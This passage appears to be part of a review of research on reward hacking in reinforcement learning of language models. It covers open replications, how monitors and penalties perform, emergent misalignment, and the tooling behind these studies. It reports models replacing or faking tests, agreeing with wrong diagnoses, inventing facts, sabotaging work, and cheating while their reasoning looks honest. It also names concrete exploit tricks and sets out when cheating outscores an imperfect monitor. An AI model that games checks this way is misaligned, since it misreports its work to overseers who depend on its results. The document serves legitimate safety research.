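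|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| The two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the imperfect rewards probably caused the misleading behavior.

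A later post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, disputes the result. One commenter asked Claude Fable 5 to look for bugs in the study's code. Claude reported truncated inputs and a few possible errors in the PPO implementation, which the commenter had not checked. Truncation could matter for the reading task, where passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, because a model that can't see the relevant part of a passage can still learn to argue better but not to answer better. Truncation would be a weaker explanation for the programming result, which involved no long passages. The trained programming model from Wen (2024), *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, is available on Hugging Face.

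### A loophole that a small model finds by itself

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) wanted a cheap, open experiment in which a model learns to cheat without anyone suggesting it. They used verl and GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would check its solution, but not that it could replace this function by writing its own with the same name.

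Before training, Qwen cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. In every run with the loophole open, it learned to cheat after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models cheated on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Some of the replacement tests did nothing, and others printed the results without checking them.

The team then compared ways to prevent this. Most used a monitor that flags cheating. The program can subtract 3 points from a flagged answer (a penalty) or leave the answer out of the update (screening). The monitors included:

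- a perfect one that used the real tests
- the same monitor with 10% or 30% of its verdicts reversed
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge.

With the perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both produced models that programmed better than those trained with no loophole, which surprised the researchers. Screening let some cheating through because it removed only the answers that cheated. Answers that solved the problem and also replaced the tests still earned a reward, so test replacement kept becoming more common.

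The probe prevented cheating in all three runs with a penalty but failed in one of the three runs with screening. Haiku was accurate only about half the time during training and failed in two of its three runs with screening. The team also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is wanted and removing that instruction afterwards. This helped a little, but results varied widely between runs.

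Cheating can still earn more than honesty when the monitor is imperfect. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a cheating answer earns 0.5 points when caught and 3.5 when not, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest wrong answer earns 0.5 points, but false alarms lower its average to 0.2. Cheating therefore earns more on a problem that the model can't solve, unless the penalty exceeds 3.75 points. If the model solves a problem in a share $p$ of its attempts, an honest attempt earns $3p + 0.2$ on average, which is more than cheating earns when $p$ is above 20%.

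### More seeds and two more tasks

The same team's follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), used ten seeds for each setting instead of three. With only three seeds, a setting that leads to cheating in half of all runs would still produce three clean runs one time in eight.

Most runs with basic monitors still ended in cheating, because the models learned to write answers that the monitors missed. Easier problems made cheating less common even without a monitor. Qwen could initially solve 20% of the standard problems, and every unmonitored run on them ended in cheating. When it trained on an easier set, of which it could initially solve 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs did. GRPO probably explains much of this difference, since it rewards cheating most when honest successes are rare.

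The follow-up also added two tasks that don't involve code. In the first, Qwen answered medical questions, and half of the patients suggested a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earned 1 point and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned only 0.5, but Qwen still learned to agree more often. The team brought the rate of agreement back down to that of a model trained without the flawed reward by using a better judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers, and easier questions.

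In the second, Qwen wrote short biographies, and the program scored their detail, accuracy and quality. The prompt contained no planted loophole. When the three scores counted equally, accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.49. When the researchers doubled only the weight on detail, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and accuracy fell to 0.11, as the model filled its biographies with invented dates, names and places.

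Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studies another naturally occurring flaw. The standard tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accept some wrong programs. Because the tests accept the same wrong programs every time, a policy can learn to write them, whereas random marking errors have no pattern to learn. In a preregistered comparison, Zhang trains with GRPO using the unmodified tests.

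Models don't always learn to cheat so readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to use them very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that these models don't easily carry the tendency to cheat from one problem to another. In Wong and colleagues' task, the models didn't need to, because the same trick worked on every problem.

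### Does cheating spread?

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught one of Anthropic's models about reward hacks, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. They reported that the model learned to cheat and that, in other tests, it also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call this spread from cheating to other misbehavior "emergent misalignment".

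Outsiders can't repeat that experiment, because Anthropic's model, tasks and training code are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute used TRL to build an open version, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models with DAPO: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. They left three loopholes open in the coding tasks. For example, a program could exit before the tests ran, or return an object that compared as equal to anything.

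In one version, the team described the loopholes in the prompt and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them anyway. In the other, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes, which the prompt didn't mention. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The worst model from the version with documents, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests. Of those 12.8 points, 10.8 came from one test in which it could frame a colleague, where it misbehaved 65% of the time. In a second run with a different seed, the rate on that test was 39%.

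The documents alone may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Two of the four models became more misaligned after training on them, before any reinforcement learning. This had not happened in Anthropic's experiments. Golechha and colleagues also replaced Anthropic's graders with a stricter one, because the originals sometimes marked gibberish or confusion as misalignment, so their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

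Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, did not tell their models about any loopholes. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a much larger open-weight model, on a wide range of coding tasks that they could cheat on. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. The researchers designed some tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS found one that did, replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

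Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training as well. The researchers then tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling the model, partway through training, that cheating was evil. Cheating dropped briefly and then returned, but scores on the other tests did not change.

Several things could explain the difference from Anthropic's result. Reading about reward hacks may lead a model to associate them with bad character, but Anthropic also saw misalignment when it described the hacks only in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples made both GPT-OSS and Kimi broadly misaligned, so both models are capable of it. Claude may have a more consistent character, so that a change in one context carries over to others. Or Yudelson and Ivanov may not have trained their models hard enough. They had trouble finding good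 training settings for Kimi, and late in its run GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens in some answers.

A commenter on their post said that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to cheat had failed, some before Anthropic's paper. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is. These open runs suggest that learning to cheat often doesn't lead to wider misbehaviour, though it evidently can.

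### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

Researchers often read a model's reasoning to catch cheating, which works less well if training makes that reasoning misleading. Golechha and colleagues compared Olmo runs without a KL penalty to runs with a coefficient of 0.02. With the penalty, the models more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated in the code. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the original model's, which contained no plans to cheat, while the reward changed the code. This comes from only a few runs, and the team doesn't claim to have established it. If it holds up, a penalty that researchers usually regard as a safeguard can make cheating harder to catch.

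Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar gap in tasks with no loophole. They used verl to train models on very few problems, sometimes only eight. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model came close to its maximum reward on eight maths problems after 55 training steps, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model took 302 steps. But on MATH-500, a separate test, Llama gained 10.8 points and Qwen 29.7. Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests it was memorising.

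Llama's reward misleadingly suggested that it was learning better. Training the models on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning made their reasoning more faithful and helped them improve on new problems.

### The code behind the studies

| Study | Code | What the researchers changed | Can others use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | trlX | Modified a version from January 2023 | The code is public, but nobody maintains trlX |
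| Wen and colleagues, 2024 | trlX, PPO | Supplied their own rewards | The code is public, with possible bugs; nobody maintains trlX |
| Razin and colleagues, 2024 | DPO; framework unconfirmed | Selected pairs of answers by similarity | Unconfirmed |
| Wong and colleagues, 2025 | verl, GRPO | Added screening and stored activations | Yes, with a fixed version of verl |
| Golechha and colleagues, 2026 | TRL, DAPO | Made training asynchronous and skipped groups with equal rewards | The training code is private, but there is a guide for standard TRL |
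| Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026 | Framework not named | Built their own coding tasks | The tasks are private; the trained models are public |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | verl, GRPO | Used their own copy of verl and added two tasks | The code is public |

The trlX studies are the hardest to repeat. Casper and colleagues tested their code with Python 3.10 and pinned it to one version of trlX, so it may still run for someone who can install the other libraries from that time. CarperAI's repository has 99 open issues, and its installation instructions don't specify a version of PyTorch, so a new user may get one released after work on trlX stopped.

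Wong's 2025 code has had more use. Wong's funding request, *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, puts the cost of the project at $7,909, including $884 for the Claude judge. A researcher who uses the code wrote there that its results replicate and that it is cheap enough to speed up research. Another user ran the standard command and reported that the model hardly cheated, for reasons that aren't clear.

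### What a safety experiment needs from a framework

| Need | What the frameworks supply | What the researchers built |
|---|---|---|
| Custom rewards | Reward functions that users write in Python | Tasks, loopholes and hidden tests |
| Access to every answer | Reward functions receive all the answers | Labels for honest, cheating and attempted cheating |
| A place for a monitor | A judge can run inside a reward function | Screening, and access to activations |
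| Control of the KL penalty | A setting for its strength | Comparisons at several strengths |
| Repeatable runs | Random seeds | Fixed software versions and many repeated runs |

Custom rewards are the best supported of these. A penalty for cheating needs only a reward function that calls a monitor and subtracts points, though GRPO's scaling can change the penalty's effect, as Han found with harm scores. The same function can save every answer to a file, so researchers can later find the step at which cheating began.

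Screening requires a change to the training loop, because the program has to remove answers after scoring them and before updating the policy. Probes require further changes, because the program also has to collect the model's activations. Wong and colleagues generated answers with vLLM but collected activations with separate Hugging Face software, which required a fifth H200 GPU. Each run with this setup took about 3.5 hours and cost about $60. They put most of their additions in separate code around verl so that others could adapt them to new versions more easily.

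Golechha and colleagues used Inspect, an evaluation tool, to run the models' programs in a sandbox, because code from a model that is learning to cheat shouldn't have access to the rest of the machine. They also rewrote parts of TRL to train faster. They kept the training code private because it depends on the institute's internal systems, so outsiders have to follow the written guide and use the slower standard version of TRL.

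Repeatability depends mostly on the researchers' own habits. A seed fixes the order of the data but can't remove the differences between vLLM and the training code. Verma's book has chapters on recording each run's settings and on treating software versions as part of the result. Repeating runs is the larger expense. At $60 a run, ten seeds for each of six settings cost $3,600. A university group might afford that for a 4-billion-parameter model, but probably couldn't afford the same number of runs for Kimi K2.5.

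### Small open models and large private ones

The most detailed experiments on stopping reward hacking used one 4-billion-parameter model with its reasoning turned off. Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways. The tasks in these experiments also had known loopholes and a reliable way to detect cheating, while a company training on thousands of tasks may not know which ones have loopholes.

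Private training code makes negative results hard to interpret. When an open replication finds less misalignment than Anthropic did, the cause could be a difference in the model, the tasks, the reinforcement learning code or earlier safety training, and outsiders can't test these one at a time. Some open researchers also restrict access to their work, including Yudelson and Ivanov, who share their tasks only on request because they worry that AI companies train on public tasks without checking them carefully.

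Size alone doesn't explain the results so far, and a model's earlier training seems to matter at least as much. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B showed almost no wider misalignment after learning to cheat, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo showed the most of any model trained with documents alone. Some failures may still appear only at scale.

The best reply to these objections is that several mechanisms have appeared in both small and large models. OpenAI's 2020 experiments showed that a policy can raise its score from a learned reward model while its answers get worse, and DeepSeek saw the same effect when it trained R1. In the small Qwen model, penalising cheating prevented it when the monitor was perfect. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic found that the same kind of penalty limited emergent misalignment in a large model.

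Inoculation prompting has a similar history. Researchers first showed that it reduced reward hacking in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic then found that it stopped cheating from spreading into wider misalignment in a larger model. Wong and colleagues' weaker results don't contradict Anthropic's finding, because they measured only cheating, not other misbehavior.

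These failures also occur in commercial models. Wong and colleagues based their three tasks on known problems: models that bypass tests, agree with users too readily or invent facts. They also mention reward hacking as a suggested explanation for a 2026 incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark.

Small training runs are good for finding out why a reward encourages cheating and whether a countermeasure can work, because the reward is calculated the same way for a model of any size. They are a poor guide to how often a leading commercial model will misbehave.

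Companies can narrow the gap without opening their training code. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open version of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Outsiders can use the model and its data to practise finding hidden goals without needing access to Claude or paying for a training run.
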